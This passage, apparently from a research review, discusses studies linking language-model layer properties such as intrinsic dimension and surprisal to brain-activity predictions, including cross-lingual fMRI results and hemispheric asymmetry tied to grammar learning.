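In a regression that also covered three speech models, surprisal had no effect on the fMRI scores once intrinsic dimension was included. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, intrinsic dimension and brain scores increased together during training. By the end of training, intrinsic dimension and the fMRI scores peaked at layer 13, and the ECoG scores peaked at layer 12.

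Any other property that peaks in the middle layers would show a similar correlation, so Cheng and colleagues tried two interventions. They fine-tuned a speech model to predict fMRI recordings, which increased both its intrinsic dimension and the information about meaning in its vectors. They also gave words random vectors with a high intrinsic dimension, which predicted brain activity poorly, with a correlation of about 0.04 compared with over 0.1 for the models' best layers. High intrinsic dimension is therefore a sign of useful features but not the cause of the match with brain activity.

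These results are good evidence against explaining brain scores by how well a layer predicts the next word. Training on prediction may still be important, because it produced the middle layers of the text models. The fine-tuning experiment used only a speech model, so it is weaker evidence about models trained on text.

### Does context help in other languages?

In May 2026, Yang, He and colleagues reported a different pattern in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They divided the brain into 416 regions and tested each regression on a ten-minute section of the story that they had not used to fit it. Multilingual BERT predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages.

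BERT's representations had no general advantage over FastText, a set of context-free word vectors that had a higher average score in every language. To isolate the effect of context, Yang and colleagues used the English recordings to compare BERT's last layer with its input vectors, which contain no information about context. The last layer explained additional variance in 46 of the 416 regions, and the input vectors explained none beyond what the last layer explained. Context therefore helps predict brain activity, but the 46 regions were not specifically the ones that other research links to processing context.

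Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension tracked the brain scores across layers. Surprisal fell with depth and intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10, while brain scores were lowest in the middle layers. This conflicts with the abstraction account, but the two studies differ in several ways. BERT saw only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while the models in the February study had at least 256 tokens of context. Yang and colleagues also measured intrinsic dimension on the story itself rather than on a broad sample of text. The story is simple, so context may matter less than usual. The brain scores were also low, with average correlations below 0.04 even in the best-predicted brain networks, which makes differences between layers hard to detect.

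### Which abilities develop along with the match

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) measured how well models of eight sizes predicted brain activity at 34 points over 300 billion training tokens. These brain scores followed the development of formal competence (knowledge of linguistic rules) more closely than that of functional competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world.

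*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that as training progresses, models predict activity in the left hemisphere, where most language processing takes place, increasingly better than activity in the right. This difference tracked accuracy on BLiMP and similar grammar tests more closely than it tracked functional abilities. The finding held in two more languages. A difference between hemispheres is harder to explain by sentence length or slow drift, because these should affect both sides in much the same way.

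The timing is still only a correlation. Models learn grammar early in training, soon after short n-grams and at about the time that induction heads appear, so any of these could be responsible. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the match with the brain directly. It describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words in the same text well. These models did worse on linguistic tasks, especially those involving syntax and meaning, and the study concludes that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that both depend on the same information, such as word meanings or sentence structure. If the training removed that information, brain scores and task performance would both fall, even if resembling a brain has no benefit in itself.
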